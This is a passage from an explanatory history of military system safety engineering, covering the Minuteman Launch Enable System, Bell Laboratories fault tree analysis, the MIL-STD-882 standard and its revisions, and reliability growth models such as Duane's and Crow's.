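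There was little time for such changes. The Air Force wanted its first Minuteman ready in July 1962, and a major change could take two years to reach an operational squadron. The committee believed that outside reviewers could have suggested all its safety features two or three years earlier, when the Air Force first inspected the design. It said concurrency made such early advice essential. The 1960 directive required only one safety study more than 90 days before a system began operating. By the 90-day point, engineers could still correct procedures but could hardly redesign the equipment.

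### A separate switch

The committee mainly recommended adding another barrier, independent of the network that carried launch orders. Members considered stationing someone in a hardened room beside every silo, with a switch to cut power to the igniter and the silo door. The Ballistic Systems Division, the Air Force office that managed Minuteman, objected that this would double each missile's operating cost over five years. It also warned that people might relax other precautions because they trusted the switch. The committee thought training could prevent that, but it looked for a cheaper barrier.

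It chose a Launch Enable System, which officers would operate from the control centers. Each center would have ten switches, one for each of its missiles. While a switch was set to safe, a tone sent by cable to the silo would keep the igniter and the door disconnected. Officers would need a four-letter code to reach the switches.

The designers then had to decide what a missile should do if the cable broke and the tone stopped. If the missile stayed disconnected, one explosion near a control center could disable ten missiles. They therefore designed the missile so that a broken cable would arm it, leaving only the original safeguards to prevent a launch. This gave up some safety in peacetime to make the force more likely to work in a war.

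The committee acknowledged that putting its new switches in the same room as the launch officers was another compromise, because anyone who seized the room might control both. It suggested that the Air Force study whether to move the switches to a higher level of command.

By December 1961 the Strategic Air Command was writing to General Schriever about the committee's effect on the Minuteman program. The Air Force did add the Launch Enable System, as confirmed by a September 1962 Bell Laboratories study, two sections of which are reprinted in Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*. Designers were also changing the equipment in the silos so that launch codes would be erased if someone opened the equipment. The committee had found that a maintenance worker could otherwise learn the codes and, given enough time, launch all of the squadron's missiles.

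### Working backward from a launch

The Bell study introduced the fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of causes that produce it. Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Laboratories with developing the method around 1961. The two main kinds of junction in a tree are the OR gate, which means any one of the causes below it is enough, and the AND gate, which means all of them must exist at the same time.

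Bell's engineers explained the method with a household hot-water tank that bursts, which they called event F. The tank bursts only if its relief valve fails (A) and the gas keeps burning. The gas keeps burning if the temperature sensor fails to signal the controller (B), the controller fails to act (C) or the gas valve fails to close (D). In Boolean algebra, where a plus sign means OR and multiplication means AND, this becomes:

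F = A × (B + C + D)

Suppose each fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year and then persists. The chance that the gas keeps burning is about 3 in 1,000, and the chance that the tank bursts is about 3 in a million. Halving the risk of a bad relief valve would halve the chance of a burst, but halving the risk of a bad sensor would lower it by only a sixth. Engineers can therefore use the tree to find which improvement would reduce the risk most.

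Fault trees were a practical way to handle the enormous number of possible combinations of events in a missile silo. An engineer building one starts from a single disaster and follows only the combinations that could cause it.

Bell's engineers began their analysis of Minuteman by supposing that the first stage had ignited accidentally. They divided the possible causes among the ignition circuits, the equipment that processed launch orders and the Launch Enable System. For example, an electrical signal could reach an igniter only if a circuit produced it and a path to the missile was open. The engineers then traced each condition to individual relays, switches and circuits.

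This work exposed ways around the safeguards. One involved the units that controlled the missile's nozzles. If a malfunction sent power to them and they became hot enough, they could ignite the propellant directly, and the missile would explode in its silo even with the Launch Enable System set to safe. The Launch Enable System was designed so that a broken cable would arm the missile, which meant that many single faults could arm it. Its branch therefore consisted mostly of OR gates.

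Failures in the warning equipment also mattered, although they could not launch a missile. A light in the control center was supposed to come on when a missile was armed. If the light's circuit failed, a missile could stay armed for a long time without anyone knowing, and a later fault would be more likely to launch it.

Boeing began planning a larger analysis for WS-133B, a later version of the Minuteman system, as its contract required. It planned to estimate the chance of an accidental launch and of a faulty launch, which it defined as an authorized launch that sends an armed warhead outside the intended area. Its engineers also had to consider hazards from maintenance equipment, including any unsafe condition that a faulty test device might leave in the missile.

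Seven companies prepared fault trees for their own equipment, and Boeing was to combine the trees and reconcile them at the interfaces between subsystems. Representatives were to meet monthly to exchange data. This gave Boeing clear responsibility for hazards between subsystems, a responsibility nobody had held on the early Atlas and Titan programs. According to Ericson, Boeing began using fault tree analysis on the entire Minuteman system in 1964, the method's first major application.

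### Shared causes

Fault tree arithmetic can make a system look extremely safe. Suppose a missile launches by mistake only if two faults exist together, and each has a 10^-4 chance of occurring in a year. If the faults are independent and persist once they occur, the chance of both occurring in the same year is 10^-8, or one accidental launch in 100 million years.

A single event, such as a fire in a room that both circuits pass through, could also cause both faults at once. If the chance of such a fire is 10^-6 a year, a hundredth of the chance of either fault on its own, the yearly chance of an accidental launch is about 10^-8 + 10^-6, or 1.01 × 10^-6. That is about a hundred times higher than it would be without the fire risk.

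Checking and repairing equipment lowers the first part of the sum. The formulas in the Bell and Boeing analyses give these results for the same two faults:

| How crews deal with the two faults | Chance of both existing together within a year |
|---|---|
| They notice neither | 10^-8 |
| They check for one every month and repair it | 5.4 × 10^-9 |
| They notice and repair one immediately | 5 × 10^-9 |
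| They find both and repair each after 48 hours | 1.1 × 10^-10 |
| They notice neither, and a shared cause also has a 10^-6 chance | 1.01 × 10^-6 |

Monitoring only one of the two faults at best halves the risk, because the other can still occur unnoticed and remain until the first one happens. Bell's engineers were surprised to find that it made no difference whether crews checked the more reliable device or the less reliable one. Finding and repairing both faults quickly lowers the risk by a factor of about 90. But this doesn't help if a fire causes both faults at once, because the repair comes 48 hours later.

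Engineers could make a similar mistake with a cause they already knew about. Suppose a launch requires two conditions. The first is met if part A or part B fails, and the second is met if parts A and C both fail. A and C failing together would then meet both conditions. If each part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of a launch is 1 in a million. An engineer who calculates the probability of each condition separately and multiplies the results gets 2 in a billion, which is 500 times too low, because this treats A as two different parts.

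Boeing warned its contractors that this error always makes an AND gate look safer than it is. They could remove it by simplifying the Boolean equation so that A was counted only once. This worked only for shared causes already on the tree, so the calculation would still leave out a fire that nobody had considered.

### Tests short of war

Engineers could still test parts of Minuteman in many ways. In Seattle they assembled a launch control system in facilities built to match the real installations as closely as practical. The Fletcher Committee found that the people there were concentrating on making the system work and had no definite plan for testing several aspects of safety. At Vandenberg, one stated aim was to certify that nobody could launch a missile by accident or without authority. The engineering subcommittee could not see how anyone would certify this, since complete certification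 "would require an infinite amount of time".

The subcommittee suggested narrower tests instead. A laboratory could run the decoder many times to measure how often it failed, and engineers could simulate other equipment on a digital computer. The subcommittee also called for permanent "devil's advocate" teams to look for weaknesses. The main committee wanted Western Electric, which was already studying Minuteman's possible failures, to try to work out a launch code from the faint electrical signals leaking from the equipment.

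Such reviews could find faults that had not shown up in everyday operation. While studying Minuteman, the committee came across a dangerous defect in the system that alerted the Strategic Air Command's aircraft, and reported it to Air Force headquarters.

The effects of a nuclear attack were much harder to reproduce. The committee did not know what a nearby explosion would do to the buried cables. Designers had used the available data to protect the equipment from the large electric currents that a nuclear blast creates, but the committee wanted a national agency to study the problem with more measurements. The missiles could also interfere with one another, because each silo relayed launch orders to its neighbors and a departing missile could wreck the relay equipment. The subcommittee expected that some missiles would not receive their orders because of this damage and damage from the enemy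 attack.

The 1963 test ban treaty then ruled out the most realistic experiments. It prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so engineers could no longer explode a warhead above a test silo or at the end of a missile's flight. They could still test warheads underground and simulate some effects of a blast. Even without the treaty, they could not have tested a whole squadron under attack, because that would have meant bombarding 50 missiles and their crews.

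### What the numbers left out

The Fletcher Committee had doubted very small probabilities even before Bell finished its study. For one piece of Minuteman equipment, the specified chance was 1 in 10^25. The committee replied that analysts were much more likely than that to have missed the worst way the equipment could fail. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they missed such a failure, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would cause a launch within ten years. That adds a risk of one in a million, which makes 1 in 10^25 negligible by comparison.

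The committee also distrusted the assumption that events were independent, especially when they involved people. It pointed out that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers occur in spurts. Launch officers had the same training, worked in similar conditions and experienced the same false alarms, so one officer's breakdown or mistake might make another's more likely. If so, multiplying the separate probabilities would understate the danger.

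Bell's engineers called their own figures "not sacred" and warned that people tend to trust a definite number and forget the assumptions behind it. They also let themselves treat a cause as impossible if they could not calculate its probability but judged it extremely small. If that cause fed an AND gate, they could ignore the whole branch. This kept the trees manageable, but one bad judgment could leave a real route to a launch out of the analysis.

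A probability that looks reassuringly small for a few missiles can also be much larger for a whole force. Bell calculated the chance that continuous random signals would form a complete launch code as 5.6 × 10^-5, or about 1 in 18,000, for ten missiles over ten years. For 600 missiles, the same calculation gives about 1 in 300. Neither figure is a forecast of accidental launches, because the continuous signals were an artificial assumption.

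Boeing's ground rules left out the people the committee worried about most. They excluded human intervention from the definition of a fault and assumed that workers had connected and operated the system properly. Under those rules, an analyst studying the silo at Walker site 5 could have included a broken cooling pump but not the commander's decision to switch the pump off.

These omissions matter less when engineers use the trees to compare designs. The missing causes may affect two versions of a circuit about equally, and an analyst can still see that it takes three faults to launch a missile in the first version but only a single fault in the second. Bell recommended its figures mainly for finding critical areas, and they were better suited to that than to proving that Minuteman was safe.

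Leveson goes further in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), arguing that analysts can assign probabilities only to random failures, and that people and software do not fail randomly. She attributes the absence of a nuclear catastrophe so far mostly to conservative engineering, including simple mechanical safeguards. By that reasoning, the added switch probably did more for Minuteman's safety than any probability Boeing could calculate, although a fault tree could help designers decide where to put one.

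A fault tree also covers only the event at its top. In December 1964, the retrorocket fired at Ellsworth and a Minuteman's reentry vehicle fell down the silo. The first stage had not ignited and nobody had ordered a launch, so the accident was neither an inadvertent launch nor a faulty one by Boeing's definitions. Even a perfect analysis of both would not have covered it.

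## The first system safety requirements and MIL-STD-882, 1962 to 1969

Boeing planned its fault trees for the later Minuteman system because its contract required a safety analysis. The Air Force had started writing safety engineering into missile requirements in 1962. By 1969 the Defense Department had a standard, MIL-STD-882, that all the armed services could apply to almost any weapon they bought.

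### From a missile exhibit to a department-wide standard

Lewis and Haug, in *The System Safety Handbook*, give the titles of the first two documents in the series.

| Date | Document | Title | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | BSD Exhibit 62-41 | System Safety Engineering for the Development of Air Force Ballistic Missiles | Air Force ballistic missiles |
| 1963 | MIL-S-38130 | General Requirements for Safety Engineering of Systems and Associated Subsystems and Equipment | Air Force systems |
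| June 6, 1966 | MIL-S-38130A | Revision of the 1963 specification | Defense Department |
| July 15, 1969 | MIL-STD-882 | System Safety Program for Systems and Associated Subsystems and Equipment: Requirements for | Defense Department |

Later accounts sometimes confuse these documents. Lewis and Haug call the 1969 standard MIL-STD-882B in one list, although the Department of Defense did not issue revision B until 1984. The government's catalog entry for the original standard, *System safety program for systems and associated subsystems and equipment, requirements for* (1969), shows that it had no revision letter, was 18 pages long, and replaced MIL-S-38130A.

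The Ballistic Systems Division, which managed Minuteman, issued the 1962 document as an exhibit, an attachment to a contract, so it bound only the companies whose contracts included it. The work was new to those companies because nobody on the early Atlas and Titan programs had been responsible for searching the whole missile for hazards.

The 1963 specification extended this work to other Air Force systems. *The State of the Science of System Safety in the Department of Defense* (Banas, 1977), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, identifies Minuteman as the first Defense Department project with binding system safety tasks. The Minuteman contract included the specification, a statement of work and a list of safety documents required from the contractor. The Air Force could now check whether the contractor had done the analysis and object if it hadn't. But the first Minuteman was due in July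 1962, so terms based on a 1963 specification came too late to shape the original design.

In 1966 the Defense Department adopted the specification as MIL-S-38130A. Army and Navy contractors could now be held to the same requirements, though each service still had to write them into its contracts.

MIL-STD-882 followed three years later. According to a catalog record, NPFC's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (1969), it was meant to provide uniform requirements for safety programs and guidelines for writing safety plans. The standard covered aircraft, ships, vehicles, missiles, spacecraft, electronics and munitions, from first concept through service.

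### What contractors had to do

Much of the 1969 wording survives in an unlikely place, Naval Sea Systems Command's *Military Specifications, Standards and Contract Clauses Specifying Controls for Protection Against Electrostatic Discharge* (1978). The command was collecting rules that could help to protect electronics from static electricity, and it reprinted long extracts from the safety standard. Under those rules, a contractor had duties at each stage:

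1. It wrote a system safety program plan. The plan explained how the contractor would meet the safety requirements, which analyses the companies on the project owed one another, and how safety information would pass between them.
2. It began with a preliminary hazard analysis, a broad study without calculated probabilities. Engineers used the results to set safety criteria in the design specifications. They had to consider lightning, stray currents and controls that might operate by accident.
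3. Its safety engineers reviewed drawings and took part in design reviews. Every program and design review had to cover safety.
4. It analyzed how people would install, test, transport, store, maintain and operate the system.
5. During production, it checked engineering changes for new hazards. If a change made the system less safe, it had to redesign the equipment or alter the procedures.
6. Once the system was in service, the safety program continued with reviews of the design and procedures in light of users' experience.

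The plan's list of who owed which analysis to whom made it harder for a hazard between two subsystems to belong to nobody.

The fourth item covered what Boeing's ground rules for its fault trees had left out, such as the commander's order to cut the power at Walker site 5. An analyst studying operating procedures might still not have anticipated that order, but the contractor now had to pay someone to look for such mistakes.

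Contractors also had to report any government design criteria that proved unsafe and recommend a correction, with evidence. They could no longer satisfy a contract just by building what the government had specified.

The sixth item kept part of fly-fix-fly. Engineers still corrected faults that appeared in service, and they were supposed to check that each correction did not create a new hazard. The standard added a large amount of work before a system entered service.

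### A loaded missile above a silo

Suppose an analyst in 1970 is studying plans for a new silo like the one at Vandenberg, where a loaded Titan I fell when the elevator brake failed. The failure rates in this example are invented.

The analyst first has to name the hazard, which here is a loaded missile hanging above the shaft. "Brake failure" is too narrow, because a loaded missile could also fall when a cable snaps, and a failed brake matters much less if the missile is empty. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), revision A of the standard, uses similar reasoning to define a hazard, so fuel counts as a hazard when it is in the wrong place, but not in itself.

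Next, the analyst rates how much harm the hazard could do. Hormuth (1977), in *A Guide to DOD System Safety Processes and Organizations*, lists four categories:

| Category | Worst likely result |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or loss of the system |
| Critical | Severe injury or illness, or major damage to the system |
| Marginal | Minor injury, illness or damage |
| Negligible | No injury, illness or damage |

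Hormuth took these definitions from revision A. We know the original standard also had four categories because a 1973 logistics standard refers to them. A fall would destroy the missile and the silo, so the analyst rates the hazard catastrophic. The 1969 standard required the contractor to eliminate or control every catastrophic or critical hazard.

The standard also set the order in which engineers should look for remedies:

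1. Design for minimum hazard. Engineers could add a drain connection at the surface, so that crews would never need to lower a loaded missile. They could also choose a missile that, like Minuteman, launches from inside its silo and needs no elevator.
2. Add safety devices. If the elevator has to carry a loaded missile, a second brake could grip when the first one slips.
3. Add warning devices. An alarm that sounds when the brake slips would be almost useless, because a free fall of 161 feet, the depth of a Titan I silo, takes about three seconds. A gauge that reveals a worn brake before the missile moves would be better.
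4. Write special procedures. Managers could require an inspection before each use and keep people away from the silo.

Procedures come last because they work only if people follow them. Marshal Nedelin's engineers already had a rule that should have cleared the R-16's pad, but he stayed beside the missile anyway. A drain connection or a second brake works regardless of the rank of the people present.

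Suppose the government rejects the surface drain as too expensive and the first brake fails once in 10,000 lowerings. A single silo with four lowerings a year has about a 0.4 percent chance of dropping a missile in ten years. A fleet with 290 lowerings a year, roughly the exercise rate estimated for Atlas F, has a 25 percent chance over the same period (1 − 0.9999^2,900). The crew at one silo could reasonably expect never to see a fall, but the fleet's commander should take the possibility seriously. Hormuth's probability scale likewise describes each level separately for one item and for a fleet.

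Hormuth also gives a maximum acceptable probability of a catastrophic event for equipment that operates on command, such as a switch: one in a million per operation. The first brake is 100 times more likely to fail than that limit allows. Adding a second brake that fails once in 1,000 uses would cut the chance of a fall to one in 10 million, as long as the brakes fail independently. If both depend on a hydraulic line that fails once in 200,000 lowerings, the chance rises to about 5 in a million, which exceeds the limit.

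If the contractor could not eliminate a catastrophic hazard or reduce its probability to a specified level, the 1969 standard now required it to present alternative controls to its customer immediately. The customer might pay for a separate hydraulic line, reconsider the surface drain or accept the risk.

A modern record of the hazard might look like this:

| Entry | Content | When it entered the rules |
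|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Loaded missile hanging above the shaft | 1969 standard |
| Severity | Catastrophic | 1969 standard |
| Controls | Second brake, wear gauge, inspection, cleared silo | 1969 standard |
| Remaining probability | About 5 in a million per lowering | 1969 where a limit was specified; part of the definition of risk from 1977 |
| Decision | Program manager accepts the risk until workers install a separate hydraulic line | Formal record in the Air Force from 1979 |

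### What later revisions added

The risk matrix that many engineers associate with MIL-STD-882, a grid of severity against probability, was a later addition. In 1977, Revision A defined risk as a combination of severity and probability and added a section on assessing it. By 2000 the Air Force Safety Agency was publishing example tables of values for assessing risk and a matrix of who could accept the remaining risk.

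A risk matrix makes it easier to decide which of several hundred hazards to spend money on first. But someone has to estimate the probability of each hazard, and for a new weapon nobody may know whether an elevator brake will fail once in 10,000 uses or once in a million. Choosing the lower estimate could move the hazard from unacceptable to acceptable without any change to the elevator. The 1969 standard avoided some of this difficulty because severity alone was enough to require action.

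The requirements for tracking hazards also became stricter. The 1969 standard required contractors to act on hazards and report on them as their safety plans prescribed. Revision A required "closed-loop procedures" to ensure that contractors resolved every hazard they identified, and later versions made hazard tracking a separate task.

Responsibility for accepting risk also became clearer. Under the 1969 standard, unresolved hazards went to the government office buying the weapon. In 1978 a Department of Defense instruction required the services to inform an assistant secretary of significant hazards in major systems before the Milestone II decision. The Air Force's *USAF System Safety Programs* (1979) required managers to document any decision to accept the risk of an identified hazard. The Air Force listed this as a change from its previous regulation. After an accident, investigators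 could use these records to find out who had known about the hazard and accepted the risk.

The Defense Department issued revision B of MIL-STD-882 in 1984, C in 1993, D in 2000 and E in 2012. The purpose of revision B was to eliminate hazards or reduce their risk to a level acceptable to the managing activity, the government office in charge, according to the abstract of *Systems safety including DOD standards*. The foreword to revision C, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882C*, adds interfaces to what engineers should design for safety. Revision D, reproduced in the Department of Defense's *MIL STD 882D System Safety* (2016), refers decisions on risk to "the appropriate authority". Revision E remains in force, and Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 System Safety* lists its Change 1, dated September 27, 2023, as current. It covers hardware and software, according to EverySpec's *MIL-STD-882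 Rev. E*. The foreword to the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* lists software safety techniques among its additions, but not AI. The System Safety Society's *System Safety Reference Documents* lists a joint-service software safety handbook, dated March 2018, for use with revision E.

### The Army, the Navy and NASA

The Army and the Navy adopted system safety after the Air Force. Banas dates the Navy's first contractual use to 1969, in Grumman's contract for the F-14 fighter. In the same year, the Navy added safety requirements to contracts for Lockheed's S-3A aircraft and a Northrop data-transmission system. By his count, the number of Naval Air Systems Command projects with system safety work then grew quickly:

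| Year | 1969 | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 | 1975 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 3 | 10 | 13 | 20 | 26 | 30 | 42 | 43 |

The table counts projects that considered safety work in their contracts, not accidents prevented, which are much harder to count. Banas also found that the services applied the requirements differently because the Defense Department had given them little or no guidance. Each service had its own contracting procedures, documents and regulations, so two companies working to the same standard could do quite different amounts of analysis.

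NASA expanded its safety work after a fire killed three astronauts in an Apollo spacecraft on January 27, 1967, during a launch rehearsal on the ground. The cabin was full of pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure and contained a great deal of flammable material. The rocket carried no propellant, and the accident review board found that the organizations responsible for the test had failed to identify it as hazardous. NASA then recruited Jerome Lederer, the Flight Safety Foundation's longtime director, to run a new safety office for human spaceflight.

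NASA published its own system safety manual in 1970. Lewis and Haug write that NASA's program closely paralleled MIL-STD-882 because the agency shared contractors, staff and missions with the Defense Department. This overlap explains the form of the program better than the fire does, because a company whose safety engineers already worked to an Air Force specification could use much the same methods on a spacecraft.

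In the late 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission hired William G. Johnson, a retired manager from the National Safety Council, because safety practices varied widely among its contractors. He drew heavily on the military and NASA programs, but the method he published in 1973 had little in common with MIL-STD-882. It used a standard tree of possible management failures and oversights.

### Whether the process becomes paperwork

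A contractor could deliver a safety plan and a thick hazard analysis on time without improving the design. The government could easily check that the documents had arrived, but only an expert could judge whether the analysts had found the important hazards. Gordon's *Engineering Safety Into Missile-Space Systems* describes the safety work in missile and space programs as a "contractually covered adjunct" to design, which busy designers could easily treat as someone else's job.

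Lewis and Haug give the example of failure modes and effects analysis, a common technique in which an engineer goes through a system's parts, asks how each might fail and records the effects. They say engineers often do this simply to satisfy an urge to "Do Safety". It can take a long time on a complex system, and analysts tend to overlook human errors, hostile environments and failures that happen together. For the Vandenberg silo, such an analysis would probably have included the elevator brake, but engineers might have filled many pages without questioning the plan to lower a fully loaded missile.

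The Navy could also neglect safety after assigning responsibility for it. Banas found that the Naval Air Systems Command's project charters named "Safety Principals" to handle safety, but the command did not enforce the charters. It also provided too few instructions and manuals, and its safety office had little support elsewhere in the organization. He based his study partly on interviews with 13 safety engineers and safety department heads at five contractors. They had a professional interest in stronger safety programs, but they also knew how the existing ones worked.

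The same thesis offers the best reply to this objection. Several weeks before a prototype F-14 was due to fire a live missile, a Grumman safety engineer was analyzing how the aircraft would be operated. A designer had relied on the wrong path for a departing missile when deciding where to put a fuel vent. The engineer concluded that the missile's exhaust would ignite the fuel system through the vent and blow up the aircraft.

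The vent was well made, reliable and easy to maintain, so specialists in those subjects had no reason to reject it. The problem was its position relative to the missile's path. A test flight might also have revealed this, but with the loss of an aircraft and perhaps its crew. Instead, Grumman reported the engineer's finding to the Navy in a quarterly hazard report, the kind of document that critics might dismiss as paperwork.

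Grumman reported 133 critical or catastrophic hazards over the three and a half years of the contract, an average of nine or ten a quarter. This count doesn't measure how many accidents the company prevented, and Banas admits that the effectiveness of system safety programs is very hard to measure.

His argument about timing is easier to accept, because moving a vent on a drawing costs far less than moving it on finished aircraft. A hazard report can therefore pay for itself even if the design fault would never have caused a crash, as long as someone would eventually have corrected it.

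Even so, a reported hazard remains until someone changes the equipment. Someone could mark a hazard "closed" in a tracking system without fixing it, repeating the error at Altus, where the records listed the misaligned oxygen connections as fixed before the silo exploded. The 1969 standard required design reviews and safety checks during production, but an inspector still had to compare the record with the hardware.

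The Defense Department has tried to limit unnecessary work. Since 1977 it has told government offices to tailor MIL-STD-882 to each project and to check for overlap with reliability and maintenance studies. Revision E restored detailed task descriptions in 2012, after an earlier revision had dropped them, but a contract that cites the standard without naming any tasks still makes only its definitions and general requirements mandatory. An office can therefore reduce paperwork, but it has to decide which analyses it can safely omit.

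## Reliability growth: test-and-fix made into a method

MIL-STD-882 required analysis before the first test, but contractors still tested their prototypes until something failed and then changed the design. The Defense Department calls this "test, analyze and fix." A National Academies panel reviewed the practice in 2015 and described a loop similar to the one Atlas engineers used.

The later method adds a forecast of how fast the system should improve. Reliability growth is the measured rise in reliability as engineers trace and fix the failures found in testing. Managers compare this growth with a planned curve, and if it falls short, they can add tests, pay for more redesign or stop the program.

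The Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a handbook for these managers, distinguishes repairs from fixes. A repair replaces a broken part with an identical one, so the system works again but is no more reliable than before. A fix changes the design, the procedures or the manufacturing process, and only fixes produce reliability growth.

Stopping the test to fix every failure is seldom practical. Most programs fix some faults during a test and the rest in a break afterward. The handbook warns that fixes begun while testing continues may be less effective because engineers start on them too early.

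Civil aviation also kept fly-fix-fly. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, calls careful use of it very effective for airliners because their basic designs change slowly. She writes that when manufacturers introduced electronic flight controls and computerized cockpits, accident rates on those aircraft rose and pilots began making different kinds of errors.

### Duane's straight line

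In 1962 J. T. Duane of General Electric proposed a formula for how reliability improves in testing. He had data on five very different groups of products, according to *Reliability Growth Projection* (Nutt, 1978), a report for the Army's missile development command. For each product, dividing the total test hours by the number of failures so far gives the cumulative mean time between failures, or cumulative MTBF.

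When he plotted this figure against test hours, with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fell close to a straight line. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that many other engineers have since seen the same pattern. A straight line on such a plot means that one quantity rises as a power of the other:

cumulative MTBF = K × T^α

Here T is the number of test hours, K is a constant and α is the growth rate. If α is zero, testing produces no improvement.

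Suppose a new radar fails twice in its first 100 test hours, for a cumulative MTBF of 50 hours, and α is 0.4. After 1,000 hours of testing, the cumulative MTBF will be 50 × 10^0.4, or about 126 hours.

The cumulative MTBF of 126 hours understates the radar's current reliability because it still includes early failures whose causes engineers have since fixed. The number of failures so far is T divided by the cumulative MTBF, which is T^(1−α)/K. Differentiating this gives the current failure rate, (1 − α) × T^(−α)/K, or 1 − α times the average rate. The current MTBF is therefore 126/(1 − 0.4), about 209 hours.

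The same formula gives the radar's progress over a much longer test:

| Test hours | Failures so far | Cumulative MTBF | Current MTBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 50 hours | 83 hours |
| 1,000 | 8 | 126 hours | 209 hours |
| 10,000 | 32 | 315 hours | 526 hours |
| 100,000 | 126 | 792 hours | 1,321 hours |

Each line of the table takes ten times as much testing as the one before and improves the radar by a factor of about 2.5. A single radar running day and night would need more than 11 years to reach the last line.

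Growth slows because common faults appear first. Suppose two radars start with an MTBF of 50 hours. One has two faults that each cause a failure every 100 hours on average, and the other has 100 faults that each cause one every 5,000 hours. Engineers test both radars for 500 hours and perfectly fix every fault they see. They will almost certainly find both faults in the first radar. In the second they will find nine or ten of the 100, and its MTBF will rise only to about 55 hours. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, describes these diminishing returns as a general property of growth testing.

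Duane thought α could be treated as 0.5 for everything. The Defense Department's handbook rejects this, citing past programs. The median α in those programs was 0.47 for missiles, with a range of 0.27 to 0.64, and 0.32 for systems measured in hours or miles. Quadrupling a system's MTBF takes 16 times as much testing if α is 0.5, but 76 times as much if it is 0.32.

Nutt doubted that the formula suited missiles at all, since it needs many trials and a missile program usually has few missiles to test. He suggested starting from the record of a similar missile and adjusting its failure rate. In his invented example, the old missile is 70 percent reliable:

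| How the new missile differs | Failure rate multiplied by |
|---|---|
| One propulsion system, not two | 0.25 |
| Complex target seeker | 3.0 |
| Tests of the design's safety margins | 0.75 |
| Severely limited test program | 1.5 |

The product is 0.84, which makes the new missile 74 percent reliable (0.70^0.84). These multipliers are judgments. An engineer who gave the seeker a 4 instead of a 3 would get 67 percent, and the new missile would look worse than the old one.

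### Crow's model and the military handbook

Duane's line made no allowance for chance. Larry Crow, a statistician at the Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, supplied one in a series of papers from 1972 to 1974. He treated failures as random events whose rate changes as testing goes on:

failure intensity at time t = λβt^(β−1)

The failure intensity is the expected number of failures per hour at a given moment. The constant λ sets the overall scale, and β equals Duane's 1 − α. Failures become rarer over time if β is below 1 and more frequent if it is above 1. For the radar, β is 0.6 and λ is about 0.126, so the intensity at 1,000 hours is 0.0048 failures per hour, or one failure every 209 hours, as before.

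Statisticians call this a nonhomogeneous Poisson process. It assumes that, given the changing rate, the numbers of failures in separate periods are independent. The handbook adds three practical conditions: the system must have many possible failures, engineers must have enough opportunities to make fixes, and the tests must resemble real use.

With these assumptions, engineers can calculate how much test results might vary by chance. The radar should fail about 8 times in 1,000 hours, but about 97 percent of such tests would produce from 3 to 14 failures. A manager who sees only five therefore has little evidence that the radar is more reliable than expected.

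The model is also wrong in some obvious ways. It gives an infinite failure rate at the start of testing, and it shows reliability rising smoothly even during a test in which nobody changes the design. Real reliability rises in steps when engineers install fixes.

The services adopted these methods gradually. General Electric had turned Duane's formula into a planning procedure by 1970, and the Navy published a guide based on it in 1975. The Defense Department issued the first version of the handbook, MIL-HDBK-189, in February 1981, which built on Duane's and Crow's work. General Electric's procedure assumed that a system would start at 10 percent of its predicted MTBF. The current handbook discourages this assumption unless a planner has exhausted every better source of information.

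The handbook's cover says it is guidance and should not be cited as a requirement. But in June 2011, according to the National Academies panel, the Army ordered managers of its major programs to put growth curves in their plans and contracts. It told them to use, by default, a newer model that tracks individual faults instead of assuming a smooth curve.

### Why testing can't rescue a weak design

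Following individual faults exposes a limit that Duane's formula hides. Managers decide not to fix some faults, such as those in equipment bought off the shelf, and a fix rarely removes a fault completely. In past programs the average fix removed about 70 percent of a fault's failure rate, with a range of 55 to 85 percent. The handbook uses these quantities to calculate the best MTBF a program could reach if it found every fault it was willing to fix:

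highest MTBF = initial MTBF / (1 − share of failures addressed × average effectiveness of fixes)

Suppose the radar starts with an MTBF of 50 hours, managers are willing to address the causes of 95 percent of its failures, and each fix is 70 percent effective. The highest possible MTBF is 50/(1 − 0.95 × 0.70), or about 149 hours. Duane's formula predicted 209 hours after 1,000 hours of testing, and its prediction keeps rising without limit as testing continues. To reach 209 hours, the engineers would have to find every fixable fault and make their fixes about 80 percent effective.

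The starting point therefore matters as much as the amount of testing. The handbook reports that systems in past programs began testing at an average of 30 percent of their eventual target MTBF. It blames low starting points for an "unacceptably high percentage" of systems that later missed their reliability thresholds in operational tests. It recommends thorough design studies before growth testing begins. Leveson and other advocates of system safety also want engineers to analyze a design early, but to look for hazards rather than failures.

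### Results in defense programs

The National Academies panel found that weapons often did badly in their first system-level test. Some failed more times in that one test than managers had planned for the whole development program, which the panel called "too common" in recent years. The panel said the likely cause was often a poor initial design, an inadequate effort to improve it, or both.

The panel's judgment of the models depended on how managers used them. It considered them reasonable for planning how many test hours to buy if the growth rate came from similar systems. It accepted them for tracking progress if analysts checked the assumptions, though it suspected that in many programs this tracking was only curve fitting. It did not support using them to predict future reliability without thorough validation, and it expected that validation would usually show that the predictions failed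 beyond the very near future.

The panel's main concern was that test conditions change. If engineers test a system in the cold and fix what breaks, then test it in the heat, they may see more failures than before even though the design has improved. Gentle laboratory tests can make a system look much more reliable than it will be in the field. The panel concluded that "reliability growth is specific to the conditions of use", but few programs test every condition separately.

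Some missile analysts also used failure discounting, in which an earlier failure counts for less once engineers think they have fixed it. The panel cites simulations in which two such methods strongly overestimated reliability, especially when the missile was improving only slightly.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, also reported disappointing results in *Defense Acquisitions* (2020). The seven programs it examined, including the F-35 fighter and the V-22 tiltrotor aircraft, often put schedule and cost ahead of reliability work, and their systems were generally less reliable than promised. GAO deliberately included older programs with known reliability problems, so its sample can't show how common such problems were. Its more favorable examples were four companies that looked for weak components early in development, before building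 a whole product.

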